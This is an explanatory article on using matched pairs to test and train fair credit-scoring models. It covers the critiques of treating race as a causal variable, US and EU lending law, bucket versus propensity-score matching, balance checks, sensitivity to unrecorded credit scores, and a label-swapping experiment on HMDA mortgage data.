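*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, the 2026 study of credit decisions, adds the label to the list. For each applicant, the researchers look for the person in the other group who received the same label and has the most similar finances:

i* = argmin ‖x_F − x_{i,F}‖, over all i with a_i = 1 − a and y_i = y.

Here F is the set of financial features, which the researchers put on a common scale before measuring the distance. A feature belongs in F if it reflects ability to repay, lending law permits its use, and it isn't a strong proxy for a protected attribute. For US mortgage data, they used income, loan amount, property value, loan term and two debt ratios, and excluded the applicant's county and census tract.

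Researchers have used the pairs to check whether a model scores both partners for the same reasons. They calculate how much each column contributed to each partner's score, and during training they penalise differences between the two sets of contributions. On a German credit dataset, models trained with three standard fairness methods gave about 90 percent of people the same prediction as their partner but for different reasons. With the penalty, the figure was 17 percent.

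The researchers match partners on the label because a model might have sound reasons to weigh a good risk's finances differently from a bad risk's. They claim no causal validity for the pairs because they use no causal graph. They match on finances as they stand, including any effects of race or sex, and the partners may differ in every column outside F.

Matching pairs on the label can hide unfair decisions if the label records those decisions. In the study's notation, a label of 1 can mean that a lender approved the loan. Pairing approved applicants with each other, and refused applicants with each other, makes the approval gap within pairs exactly zero, however unfairly the loan officers decided.

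If a lender matched each Black applicant to a white applicant with the same label and trained only on those pairs, the model would hide the discrimination and also apply to everyone the harsher standard that officers had applied to Black applicants. In the high-income bucket of the earlier lending example, officers approved 40 of 50 Black applicants and 855 of 950 white applicants. The matching selects 40 approved and 10 refused white applicants, so the white approval rate in the training data falls from 90 to 80 percent. The model learns a score of 0.80 for the bucket, compared with 0.85 from ordinary pairs. In the low-income bucket, the score is 0.70 if the lender reuses white partners when there are too few. Starting from the white applicants and searching for Black partners would give scores of 0.90 and 0.80, so the scores depend on which group the lender starts from.

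Matching on the label also makes the partners less alike in ways the file does not record. If officers demanded more of Black applicants, an approved Black applicant probably had strengths that her approved white partner lacked.

Repayment would be a better label for this purpose because it provides information about the borrower rather than the officer, but the researchers acknowledge that refused applicants have no repayment record.

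### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

All these lists rest on the assumption that race is one characteristic among others, so an analyst can hold the others fixed and measure the effect of race. In the textbook *Causality*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes a court's test based on this idea, which is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes the objection that this test wrongly equates race with skin colour.

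Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, develops that objection. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white make-up to see how people treat a white man in New York. She accepts that such disguises are possible, so her complaint is not the familiar one that nobody can change a person's race. It concerns what race is:

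1. To count as a treatment in the statistical sense, race must be something that can differ between two otherwise identical people.
2. The only things that can differ in this way are the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.
3. Most scholars hold that racial categories are not natural kinds. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs created them and gave the signs their meaning.
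4. On that view, where people live and what they earn are part of what makes race a social category, and are not separate facts that happen to be correlated with it.
5. An analyst who holds all of them fixed has therefore isolated the effect of a sign, and has not isolated the effect of race.

Kohler-Hausmann still counts it as evidence of discrimination when a bank in a paired test treats a Black tester worse than a white tester with the same finances. In her view, it is evidence because most people hold the moral belief that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because of causal inference, as researchers claim. Choosing what to match on means deciding what a lender may fairly consider, given how race has shaped people's circumstances.

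Her argument is a weak objection to a lender that declares its admissible attributes and claims only to treat similar borrowers alike, because that lender has already made its moral judgement public. It is a stronger objection to a lender that matches on every available column and calls the remaining 4 points "the effect of race".

#### Treating perceived race as the cause

The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin gave the most widely accepted reply, which is to study the person making the decision instead of the applicant. The treatment is then whether the loan officer perceives the applicant as Black or white, which an experimenter can vary by changing a name or a photograph.

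Defining the treatment as the officer's perception of the applicant also lets the lender match on income and debts while following the advice not to match on anything the treatment affected. The applicant's income and debts already exist when the officer forms that perception, so it can't have affected them.

The reply works only if the analyst correctly identifies when the officer perceives the applicant's race. If an officer meets an applicant, notices her race and steers her towards a smaller loan, the loan amount is a result of the treatment, and matching on it would conceal the steering. Kohler-Hausmann adds that the method requires "Black" and "white" to mean the same thing to every officer, however each came to perceive the applicant's race.

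The question has also become narrower. In the invented loan file, the effect of perceived race is at most the last 4 points. That effect doesn't include whatever earlier employers, schools and landlords did to the applicants' incomes and addresses.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even this narrower effect has no clear boundary. An officer who perceives an applicant as Black may at the same moment form beliefs about her wealth or her neighbourhood. Researchers who hold wealth constant must either assume that perceiving race involves no beliefs about wealth, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible, or accept that it does and remove those beliefs from the effect because they think a lender may fairly act on wealth. If they do the second, they are using a view about fairness to choose which characteristics the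 pair shares, and they should say so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject statistical tests of discrimination, but they ask researchers to state what they think race is and which treatment they consider just.

#### Breaking race into components

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead regard race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status, and propose studying the ones that somebody could change. A lender could then estimate how an applicant's address affects her chances of getting a loan by matching on income, debts and the other components. This suits matched data well because each question determines which characteristics a pair should share. However, the answers do not add up to a single effect of race, and someone who accepts Kohler-Hausmann's argument would say that an address affects a loan decision in this way only because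 of its racial history. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that both replies and Kohler-Hausmann's rejection of causal methods are inadequate.

Alvarez and Ruggieri think the critics overlook computed counterfactuals, which let income and savings change along with the protected attribute. They describe their method as an attempt to put Kohler-Hausmann's critique into practice. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) questions a related approach, which allows race to influence a decision only along paths the analyst considers fair. The analyst still switches race from Black to white at the top of a diagram and traces the consequences, and so still treats race as a separate variable with its own effects.

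### Using race to prepare data under US and EU law

The law restricts how a lender may use race to form pairs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars them from asking applicants about race, though mortgage lenders must collect this information for government monitoring. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* interprets these rules as a ban on applying different underwriting standards to different groups. A model trained on matched pairs applies one standard and does not take race as an input, but the lender used race to choose the training records, and neither the Act nor Regulation B says whether that is lawful. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann expect many disputes over what the Supreme Court prohibited when it ended affirmative action in university admissions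 in 2023, and a challenge to race-conscious training data could raise similar questions. EU law addresses the data more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits most processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, but the AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The exception applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice, and the developer must protect the sensitive data and later delete them. Even when the developer may process the data, the finished model could still breach equality law. As Alvarez and Ruggieri point out, EU law also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, and a lender can be liable for it without intending harm.

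## How alike are the matched people, and what bias remains?

Even when a lender matches on the right characteristics, the two groups can still differ. People in the same income bucket may have quite different incomes, some applicants have no match, and the loan officers may have known things that aren't in the file. Statisticians call the covariate differences that remain after matching "residual imbalance", and they disagree about whether buckets or propensity scores leave less of it.

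### Differences within a bucket

In the income bucket from $53,000 to $107,000, Black applicants might earn $72,000 on average and white applicants $80,000. Such a difference is likely if Black applicants have lower incomes overall, because more of them will be near the bottom of the bucket. If the chance of approval rises by 0.2 percentage points for every $1,000 of income, whatever the applicant's race, white applicants in the bucket will be approved 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 percentage points more often. A lender that treats everyone in the bucket as identical would mistake those 1.6 points for discrimination.

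Wan defines the difference within a bucket c as

δ_c = E(X | A = 1, C = c) − E(X | A = 0, C = c),

where X is the original covariate, C is its bucket, and A is 1 for the protected group. Here δ is 72,000 − 80,000 = −$8,000. Collecting more data does not shrink it. The larger the sample, the closer the two averages come to $72,000 and $80,000, so the measured difference settles at $8,000 instead of zero. When Wan increased the size of a simulated data set from 2,500 to 12,500 people, the imbalance left by the buckets did not approach zero.

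A large sample can even make the mistake more convincing. If officers approve about 80 percent of applicants, a gap of 1.6 points between two groups of 500 is well within random variation. Between two groups of 50,000, the same gap is about six standard errors from zero, and a lender might report it as clear evidence of discrimination.

Iacus and colleagues compared 297 trainees from a US job-training programme with 2,490 people from a national survey. The survey group had earned $15,858 more on average in 1974, before the training. Matching on buckets of earnings, age, education and other covariates reduced this gap to $1,159, but the trainees had still earned less. Using more buckets for 1974 earnings reduced the gap only to $1,047.

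The same researchers prove that the width of the buckets limits the error. For a single covariate, the error cannot exceed the bucket's width multiplied by the steepest rate at which the outcome changes with the covariate. In the lending case this limit is 54 × 0.2 = 10.8 points, far above the actual error of 1.6, so the guarantee is of little use when buckets are this wide.

Differences within a bucket also affect a model trained on the pairs. Suppose each group's incomes in the bucket roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $14,000. Then about 66 percent of the people earning $60,000 are Black, compared with 32 percent of those earning $95,000. If officers approved Black applicants 10 percentage points less often at every income, a model without the race column would score the two incomes 10.4 points apart. Income itself accounts for 7 of those points, and the other 3.4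 arise because the model uses exact income as a proxy for race.

#### The cost of narrower buckets

Splitting this bucket into three, each $18,000 wide, would reduce the difference in average income within each to about $1,100 and the false gap in approvals to about 0.2 points. But narrower buckets create more cells, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of covariates. Suppose the lender has 10,000 white applicants and each is equally likely to fall into any cell. The table shows the chance that a Black applicant shares a cell with at least one of them.

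| Covariates | Three buckets each | Nine buckets each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 6 | 100% | 2% |
| 8 | 78% | Less than 0.1% |

Iacus and colleagues point out that 20 covariates with only two buckets each produce more than a million cells. They add that real covariates are usually correlated, so people cluster in far fewer cells. In their experience, most data sets yield a reasonable number of matches. In Wan's simulations, however, matching on seven covariates with automatically chosen buckets discarded so many people that the estimates became unstable.

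A lender can make the pairs more alike without adding cells. It can pair each Black applicant with the white applicant in the same cell whose income is closest, rather than with one drawn at random. Iacus and colleagues recommend combining cells with closest matching in this way because the partners still cannot differ by more than the width of a bucket.

Researchers who want to estimate an effect can also match on wide buckets and then use a regression to adjust for the original covariate values. In one of Wan's simulations, this removed almost all the bias even with three buckets per covariate, because the regression had the right form. With the wrong form, the estimate was 0.64, while the true effect was 1.75.

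### People without a match

One-to-one matching drops some white applicants only because their cell contains more white than Black applicants. This does little harm, since similar people remain in the cell and weights can make up for the lost numbers. The problem is more serious when a cell contains only one group, because the file then has no comparison for anyone in that cell.

People without a match tend to have combinations of covariates that are common in only one group. If white applicants in a dataset are richer, the unmatched people might be white applicants with very high incomes and almost no debt, and Black applicants with very low incomes and heavy debts. The matched applicants would then mostly have moderate incomes and debts.

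In the job-training data, 121 of the 297 trainees had no match. The people who remained were younger than the full group, earned less, and had middling levels of education. For the 176 matched trainees, Iacus and colleagues estimated that the training had lowered earnings in 1978 by $1,224. They then tried to estimate the effect on all 297 trainees, using different ways of filling in for the missing comparisons:

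| How they treated the 121 unmatched trainees | Estimated effect on all 297 |
|---|---|
| Applied the regression from the matched people | −$555 |
| Fitted a separate regression to the unmatched people | −$1,323 |
| Did the same after removing survey members outside the trainees' range | −$3,778 |

The estimates for everyone differ by more than $3,000 because they depend on assumptions about people who had no good comparison. Reporting only the $1,224 estimate avoids those assumptions, but that estimate applies to a different group.

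A lender faces the same choice. Suppose it can match 800 of its 1,000 Black applicants with white partners, and its officers approved those 800 at a rate 4 percentage points lower than their partners' rate. If the officers treated the other 200 fairly, the average penalty for all 1,000 was 3.2 points. If they approved those 200 at a rate 20 points lower than they would have approved similar white applicants, the average was 7.2 points. The lender cannot tell from the matched data which figure is closer to the truth. The trained model will also have to score future applicants like the unmatched 200, although its training data included nobody like them.

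Wide buckets can hide this problem by giving people partners who are not comparable. *A Comparison of Methods for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) tested ten methods for comparing patients in a drug trial with patients outside it. In some of its simulations, many people had almost no chance of being in one of the two groups. Matching with only two buckets per covariate still found partners for many of them, and the estimates were among the most biased. A low number of unmatched people is therefore reassuring only if the buckets are narrow.

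### Characteristics nobody recorded

Narrow buckets and complete overlap do not remove the bias caused by a characteristic missing from the data. Wang and colleagues simulated a fourth covariate that affected both treatment and outcome, then left it out of the analysis. All ten methods gave biased estimates, including those that did not use matching. An analyst can only ask, as Khademi and colleagues did, how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

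The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a widely used way to answer that question for matched pairs. If matching has captured everything relevant, each member of a pair was equally likely to be the Black one. A hidden factor, such as a credit score, could change those odds. Rosenbaum's method supposes that the probability P that a given member is the Black one stays within the limits

1 / (1 + Γ) ≤ P ≤ Γ / (1 + Γ).

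The number Γ (gamma) is the largest odds ratio that the hidden factor could produce. When Γ is 1, P must be one half and there is no hidden bias. When Γ is 2, P can be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 matched pairs. In 800 of them, the two partners received the same decision. In 130 pairs the officers approved only the white partner, and in 70 they approved only the Black partner. The approval gap is (130 − 70) / 1,000, or 6 percentage points. Only the 200 pairs with different decisions enter the test:

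1. Assume that race had no effect on any decision.
2. Choose a value of Γ.
3. Take the worst case, in which the hidden factor decided who was refused in all 200 pairs and made the refused partner as likely to be Black as Γ allows. That probability is Γ / (1 + Γ).
4. Calculate the chance that the refused partner would be Black in 130 or more of the 200 pairs.
5. Increase Γ until this chance exceeds 5 percent.

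| Γ | Probability that the refused partner is Black | Chance of 130 or more such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 0.4% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 8% |

The chance reaches 5 percent when Γ is about 1.44. So if people with low credit scores had 1.44 times the odds of being Black as people with the same income and debts but high scores, the lender could no longer rule out credit scores as the whole explanation. At a Γ of 130/70, or about 1.86, credit scores could produce the entire 6-point gap on average.

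The plausibility of an odds ratio of 1.44 depends on credit scores, so it can't be judged from the matched file. The lender might find out by obtaining scores for a sample of its applicants. The test is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden factor determines every split decision. A common alternative, the E-value, measures how strongly the factor would need to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. Wang and colleagues recommend such tests but advise caution in interpreting E-values.

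Neither calculation corrects the training data. A lender that finds its result fragile still has the same pairs, and its model will still learn from decisions that may partly reflect credit scores. Analysts who compute counterfactuals from a causal model face a similar problem, and Kilbertus and colleagues' test for hidden correlations is the equivalent calculation for that method.

### Buckets or propensity scores?

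Propensity-score matching doesn't use buckets, so it avoids the systematic difference within them. But two people it matches can differ in every covariate as long as their scores agree, as Reed and Clark did. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over which problem is worse.

#### The argument for buckets

Iacus and colleagues criticize propensity-score matching because, unlike buckets, it does not let the analyst cap the mismatch in advance. In the job-training data, it left a gap of $3,707 in 1974 earnings, about three times the gap buckets left. Adding the square of 1974 earnings to the regression that estimates the score improved the fit but widened the gap to $3,809. Buckets are also less sensitive to small errors in the data. After the researchers added random errors to recorded earnings, bucket matching kept 98 percent of the same comparison people, while propensity-score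 matching kept 70 percent.

They also ran 5,000 simulations in which the training raised everyone's earnings by exactly $1,000. The average error was $260 with propensity scores and less than $1 with buckets. The estimates also varied much less with buckets: their standard deviation was $111, compared with $1,026 for propensity scores. However, bucket matching kept only 86 of the 151 trainees on average. Losing the others could not change the right answer in this simulation, because the training had the same effect on everyone. Losing applicants could change the right answer in a real file, where officers may treat some Black applicants worse than others.

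King and Nielsen (2019) go further in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, arguing that propensity-score matching can make the groups less alike. They compare it with an experiment that assigns people to groups by tossing a coin. The groups will be alike on average over many such experiments, but they may differ by chance in any single one. Matching on the covariates themselves imitates a better experiment, which first pairs similar people and then tosses a coin within each pair.

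The harm comes from discarding more people after the scores already agree closely. The remaining differences in score are almost no help in telling who resembles whom, so a stricter caliper removes people more or less at random. King and Nielsen illustrate the effect of random removal with two perfectly balanced groups, each containing one man and one woman. If we remove one person from each group at random, the two people left have the same sex only half the time. The rest of the time, the groups are as unbalanced as they can be.

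King and Nielsen analysed each of 100 simulated data sets with 512 different regressions. As they tightened the caliper on the propensity score, the 512 estimates first came closer together and then spread apart again. With nearest-neighbour matching on Mahalanobis distance, the estimates kept coming closer together. They found the same pattern in two published studies, one on civic education in Kenya and one on sudden cuts in foreign aid. Stricter propensity-score matching made the imbalance worse, whereas buckets and Mahalanobis distance kept improving the balance. They found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets.

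They do accept that propensity scores can help when the groups are very different to begin with, and they don't object to using the scores for weighting. They also concede that any method will do damage if the analyst keeps discarding people after the method has used all the information in the covariates.

#### The argument for propensity scores

Wan replies that these comparisons measure the wrong kind of imbalance. Differences within propensity-score pairs cancel out over many pairs, but differences within buckets mostly point in the same direction. King and Nielsen and others used measures, such as Mahalanobis distance and L₁, that ignore direction and so count harmless chance differences as bias. Wan instead averaged the signed differences over many simulated samples and found that propensity-score matching balanced the groups better than buckets did.

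He also objects to judging a method by the results when a researcher tries hundreds of regressions and reports the largest estimate. That practice would bias the answer even in a randomised trial.

In one of his simulations, the true effect was about 0.72. Without regression adjustment, the error was 0.014 with propensity scores, 0.036 with automatically chosen buckets, and 0.51 with only three buckets per covariate. The table shows each error as a share of the true effect to compare these results with those of Iacus and colleagues.

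| Simulation | Regression for the propensity score | Propensity scores | Automatic buckets | Three buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iacus and colleagues | Wrong form | 26% | 0.1% | – |
| Wan | Right form | 2% | 5% | 71% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the regression that estimates the propensity score. Wan's regression had the correct form, and he points out that the one used by Iacus and colleagues did not. He acknowledges that propensity scores can be more biased than buckets when the regression is wrong, and suggests estimating the score with a flexible machine-learning method. A lender never knows the correct form, so Wan's 2 percent is a best case. The advantage over automatic buckets was also small. The typical total error, including random variation, was 0.078 with propensity scores and 0.079 with the buckets.

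Wang and colleagues' comparison is useful because they weren't defending either method. Their propensity-score regression left out squared terms and an interaction that affected who received the treatment. Even so, propensity-score matching had the smallest bias of the ten methods when the groups overlapped poorly and a covariate had a curved effect on the outcome. Dividing each covariate into two buckets gave the largest bias in many of their settings, while five buckets usually gave a small bias. They caution that their results may not apply in other circumstances, and their simulations had only about 50 treated people each.

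#### Which should a lender use?

The simulations suggest that the number of buckets matters more than the choice between the two methods. A lender with thousands of applicants and three or four important covariates can use narrow buckets and will know the largest possible difference within any pair. With 15 covariates, it may have to choose between buckets so wide that they match very different people and buckets so narrow that hardly anyone has a match. Propensity scores are then better for balancing the whole training set, particularly a large one, where chance differences are small.

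They remain a poor choice for comparing individual partners or, as Liu and colleagues note, for estimating how a treatment affects a particular kind of person.

The lender could also match exactly on a few important covariates and use propensity scores for the rest. King and Nielsen found that 14 percent of the applied articles they reviewed did something like this. They warn that the better the first step balances the groups, the sooner it becomes harmful to discard more people by propensity score. The lender should therefore avoid a very strict caliper in the second step and check the balance each time it tightens the caliper.

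### What the balance checks can miss

Researchers often skip the balance check or do it only once. Of the 230 applied articles in King and Nielsen's review, only 6 percent checked the balance and revised the matching in response.

#### Standardised mean differences

The usual check computes d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the covariate's standard deviation. If one group's average income were $8,000 higher in every income bucket and both groups' standard deviations were $40,000, d would be 0.2 in absolute value. This is twice the customary limit of 0.1, so the check would detect the imbalance.

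The limit of 0.1 on the standardized difference, d, can easily miss a similar gap in income. A few very rich applicants could raise the standard deviations to $100,000, and the same $8,000 gap would then give a d of 0.08, which passes. The effect on approvals would still be 1.6 points, because it depends on dollars, not standard deviations. The limit is also the same for every covariate, regardless of how much each one matters. A difference of 0.09 in income may be worse than a difference of 0.2 in a column that the loan officers ignored.

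Averages can hide differences that cancel out. Black applicants might earn $8,000 less than white applicants in one bucket and $8,000 more in another of the same size, leaving d at zero. If approval depends more on income in the first bucket, the effects on approvals will not cancel. Averages also don't show differences in spread.

#### Predicting race from the matched covariates

Ghoba and Colaner test whether a model can predict race in pairs it has not seen. Guessing would be right half the time, since the groups are equal in size. This check is more demanding than comparing averages because it can detect combinations of columns that differ between the groups even when every average agrees.

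The model must use the original values, not the buckets. If incomes follow the bell curves described above, the best possible guess of a person's group from exact income would be right about 61 percent of the time in the bucket from $53,000 to $107,000. A model that used only the bucket would be right 50 percent of the time, so the lender would wrongly conclude that the groups were alike.

A result near 50 percent can also mean that the model was too simple or the test too small. If the average incomes differed by $2,000 instead of $8,000, the best guess would be right about 53 percent of the time. A test on 400 people could not reliably distinguish that from chance.

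#### Differences inside the pairs

Both checks compare groups, so a file can pass them even if the partners are as different as Reed and Clark. A lender that plans to compare partners should also report the typical size of the difference within pairs, ignoring its direction. Wan's objection to such measures doesn't apply here, because an opposite difference in one pair doesn't make the partners in another pair more alike.

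None of these checks can detect a difference in credit scores, because the file doesn't contain the scores. The checks also cover only the matched people, so discarding everyone who is hard to match will improve the checks' results. The lender should report how many people of each race it discarded, and how their incomes and debts compared with those of the people it kept.

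## A direct test on mortgage applications

Ghoba and Colaner tested matching on real loan records by training the same kinds of model with and without it. Their data came from reports that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), a 1975 law. It requires many US lenders to report the applications they receive, including each applicant's race, and these lenders make about 90 percent of mortgage loans. Ghoba and Colaner chose 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and kept only home-purchase applications from Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. That left 3,186,974 applications, 362,652 of them from Black applicants. Lenders had approved 89.8 percent of the white applicants and 76.7 percent of the Black applicants.

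### How they built the pairs

The two people in a pair had to agree on seven covariates. Four were categories: state, sex, type of loan, and lien status, which records whether the lender would have first claim on the house. The other three were numbers, which Ghoba and Colaner sorted into buckets with these boundaries:

| Covariate | Bucket boundaries |
|---|---|
| Income | $32,000, $53,000, $107,000, $374,000 |
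| Debt-to-income ratio | 0, 20, 30, 36, 40, 45, 50, 60 percent |
| Loan as a share of the house's value | 40, 60, 79, 81, 90, 100 percent |

Some of these boundaries fall where lending practice changes. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) found that refusal rates across more than 30 million applications jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) found that many applicants borrow just under 80 percent of the house's value, and loans of that size have their own narrow bucket here. The income buckets are much wider, so an applicant who earns $110,000 can be paired with one who earns $370,000.

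The seven covariates allow roughly 450,000 combinations, but Ghoba and Colaner still found partners for 339,849 of the Black applicants, or 94 percent, partly because the file contained almost eight white applicants for every Black one. They required partners to have similar missing entries, and after matching they filled each blank with the covariate's average.

For their balance check, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict race. Its area under the curve (AUC) on the held-out pairs was 0.55. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen Black applicant as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white applicant, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

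Ghoba and Colaner describe an AUC of 0.55 as nearly random and conclude that no significant proxy for race remained. This is a little generous, because the test pairs contained about 170,000 people, and in a sample that large chance alone would rarely push the AUC above 0.503. If the whole signal came from one normally distributed covariate, an AUC of 0.55 would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.18, above the customary limit of 0.1. The two people in each pair share every bucket, so the signal must come from differences in their exact values within the buckets.

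### Four training set-ups

Ghoba and Colaner compared four ways of preparing the training data:

- **All features:** the model trains on the full file and uses race as an input.
- **No race:** the model trains on the full file without the race column.
- **Matched:** the model trains only on matched pairs, without the race column.
- **Matched and swapped:** the model trains on the same pairs without race, but a coin toss for each pair decides whether the partners exchange labels.

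The researchers held out a quarter of the pairs for testing and removed those people from the training data in every set-up. They never swapped labels in the test pairs. One task was to predict whether the lender approved the application, and the other was to predict the interest rate. HMDA files give a rate only for loans that lenders made, and the paper does not explain how it treated pairs in which a lender had refused one of the two applicants.

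Their measure of unfairness was the within-pair gap,

gap = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ(b) − ŷᵢ(w)|,

where n is the number of test pairs and ŷᵢ(b) and ŷᵢ(w) are the predictions for the Black and the white partner in pair i. For approvals, a gap of 0.01 means that partners' predicted chances differ by one percentage point on average. For interest rates, it means that their predicted rates differ by 0.01 percentage points.

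| Set-up | Approval, neural network | Approval, random forest | Interest rate, linear regression | Interest rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.0771 | 0.0366 | 0.1124 | 0.0317 |
| No race | 0.0224 | 0.0042 | 0.0244 | 0.0316 |
| Matched | 0.0236 | 0.0074 | 0.0229 | 0.0297 |
| Matched and swapped | 0.0249 | 0.0063 | 0.0218 | 0.0217 |

Dropping race cut the gap by 71 to 89 percent in three of the four columns. Matching then made both approval gaps slightly larger. Matching and swapping reduced the interest-rate gaps, with the greatest effect on the random forest, where dropping race had barely changed the gap and matching and swapping together cut it by 31 percent.

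Ghoba and Colaner conclude that balancing the data does not guarantee a perfectly fair model. They add that the remaining gaps may be negligible in practice, since 0.02 percentage points is smaller than the increments by which interest rates usually change. On a $200,000 loan, that difference is about $40 a year.

The small differences in the table are hard to interpret. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the choice of model mattered more than matching. Without race, the neural network's approval gap was five times the random forest's. Matching also shrank the training set from about 3 million people to about 510,000. A model trained on fewer people can have more erratic predictions, which would widen the gap even if balance did no harm. Training another model on 510,000 people drawn at random from the full file would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of a smaller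 training set.

The same caution applies to accuracy. The linear regression's typical error in predicting interest rates fell from 0.911 to 0.865 percentage points with matching, but the test set also consisted of matched people, so the matched training set resembled it more closely than the full file did.

### What the remaining gap measures

A model that does not use race gives the same prediction to any two people with the same covariates. If matched partners had identical values for all seven covariates, the gap would have been zero for every model trained without race, including one that used income as a proxy for race. The gaps in the last three rows of the table exist only because partners in the same bucket can have different incomes, debt ratios or loan-to-value ratios.

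Such differences may have nothing to do with race. Suppose both groups' incomes are spread evenly over the bucket from $53,000 to $107,000, and a model's approval score rises by 0.002 for every $1,000 of income. The incomes of two people drawn at random from the bucket would differ by $18,000 on average, a third of its width, so their scores would differ by 0.036 on average. That is a larger gap than any of the approval models without race produced, and pairs of white applicants would show it too. Dividing the bucket into three equal parts would reduce the gap to 0.012 without changing the model.

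The measure also ignores the direction of the differences. The gap is 0.02 whether the Black partner's score is 2 points lower in every pair, or 2 points lower in half of the pairs and 2 points higher in the other half. Only the first pattern puts Black applicants at a disadvantage. Averaging the signed differences would distinguish the two patterns.

The within-pair gap therefore detects direct use of race well but use of proxies poorly. This largely explains why dropping race changed the gap so much. It also explains how matching could widen the gap, since any change that makes predictions vary more within a bucket will widen it, whether or not the model has become less fair.

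### What swapping labels can change

Ghoba and Colaner swapped labels to imitate a randomised trial. After the coin tosses, each partner in a pair is equally likely to hold either label, so race no longer helps to predict the label, even through factors the file doesn't record. This spreads the bias evenly over both partners rather than removing it, although they say that it "guarantees that all biases in the data due to racial factors are removed".

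Swapping the labels within a pair does not change its number of approvals. If the lender approved the white applicant and refused the Black applicant, the pair has one approval both before and after the swap. The average label in each cell therefore stays the same. A model that used only the buckets would learn the same scores from the swapped labels as from the originals, and those scores would still contain half of any race penalty, as in the two-bucket lending example.

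Swapping can affect a model that uses exact values, because a person may receive the label of someone with a different income. Each person's expected label after the coin toss is halfway between the partners' original labels:

E(Y′ᵢ) = ½ Yᵢ + ½ Yⱼ,

where j is the partner of i.

In the earlier example of imbalance within an income bucket, a model trained on the pairs without race scored an income of $95,000 10.4 points higher than an income of $60,000. Income itself accounted for 7 of those points, and the other 3.4 came from using income as a proxy for race.

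If the lender pairs people at random within the bucket and then swaps labels, the difference falls to about 3.2 points. Swapping removes the 3.4 points of proxy discrimination, because the penalty now falls equally on both partners, but it also removes more than half of the 7 points for income. It has weakened a relationship that the lender may have had good reason to use, and this alone would shrink the within-pair gap.

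The effect should be strongest in a model that can fit fine differences within a bucket. A linear regression has a single slope for all incomes, and swapping preserves the differences between buckets that largely determine that slope. The interest-rate results are consistent with this, since swapping reduced the gap by 27 percent for the random forest and by only 5 percent for the linear regression. For approvals, swapping reduced the gap for the random forest and slightly increased it for the neural network. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the four cases, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the differences between cells.

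### Adding credit scores

Ghoba and Colaner attribute the remaining difference in outcomes between matched partners to race alone. Their data cannot support this, because the public HMDA files omit credit scores. Lenders have had to report the scores since 2018, but only regulators can see them, so García and Garriga also lacked them in 2026.

The omission is large. In the confidential files that Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) used for *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, the median credit score since 2018 was 678 for Black applicants and 739 for white applicants.

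Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also used the confidential files, and their method is close to coarsened exact matching. They sorted credit scores into buckets 10 points wide and debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios into buckets 5 percentage points wide, then compared applicants within each combination. Among 4.1 million applications for standard 30-year home-purchase loans, the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants fell from 8.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Comparing only applicants who used the same lender reduced it to 2.7. The gap in interest rates fell from 0.178 to 0.004 percentage points.

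Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Their data included recommendations from automated underwriting systems, which assess an application's risk for government-backed lending and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Adjusting for those recommendations cut the refusal gap from 9 percentage points to 4.3. Also adjusting for credit scores, debts, income, location, lender and other details cut it to 2.

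| Study | Credit scores included | Refusal gap before adjustment | Refusal gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and Garriga | No | 15.1 points | 7.8 points |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Yes | 8.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Yes | 9 points | 2 points |

The studies cover different years and types of loan, so credit scores do not account for all of the difference between the rows. But the pattern suggests that much of the approval gap between matched partners in Ghoba and Colaner's study would have disappeared if they had also been able to match on credit scores.

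Researchers disagree about what explains the last 2 or 3 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues found that the automated systems' rate of recommending approval was 1.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded risk factors. Since these systems are not allowed to consider race, the applicants must have differed in something else, such as savings. The unexplained racial gap was also larger at lenders that were stricter with white applicants, and close to zero at the most lenient lenders. Bhutta and colleagues infer that unrecorded risks explain at least part of the 2 points.

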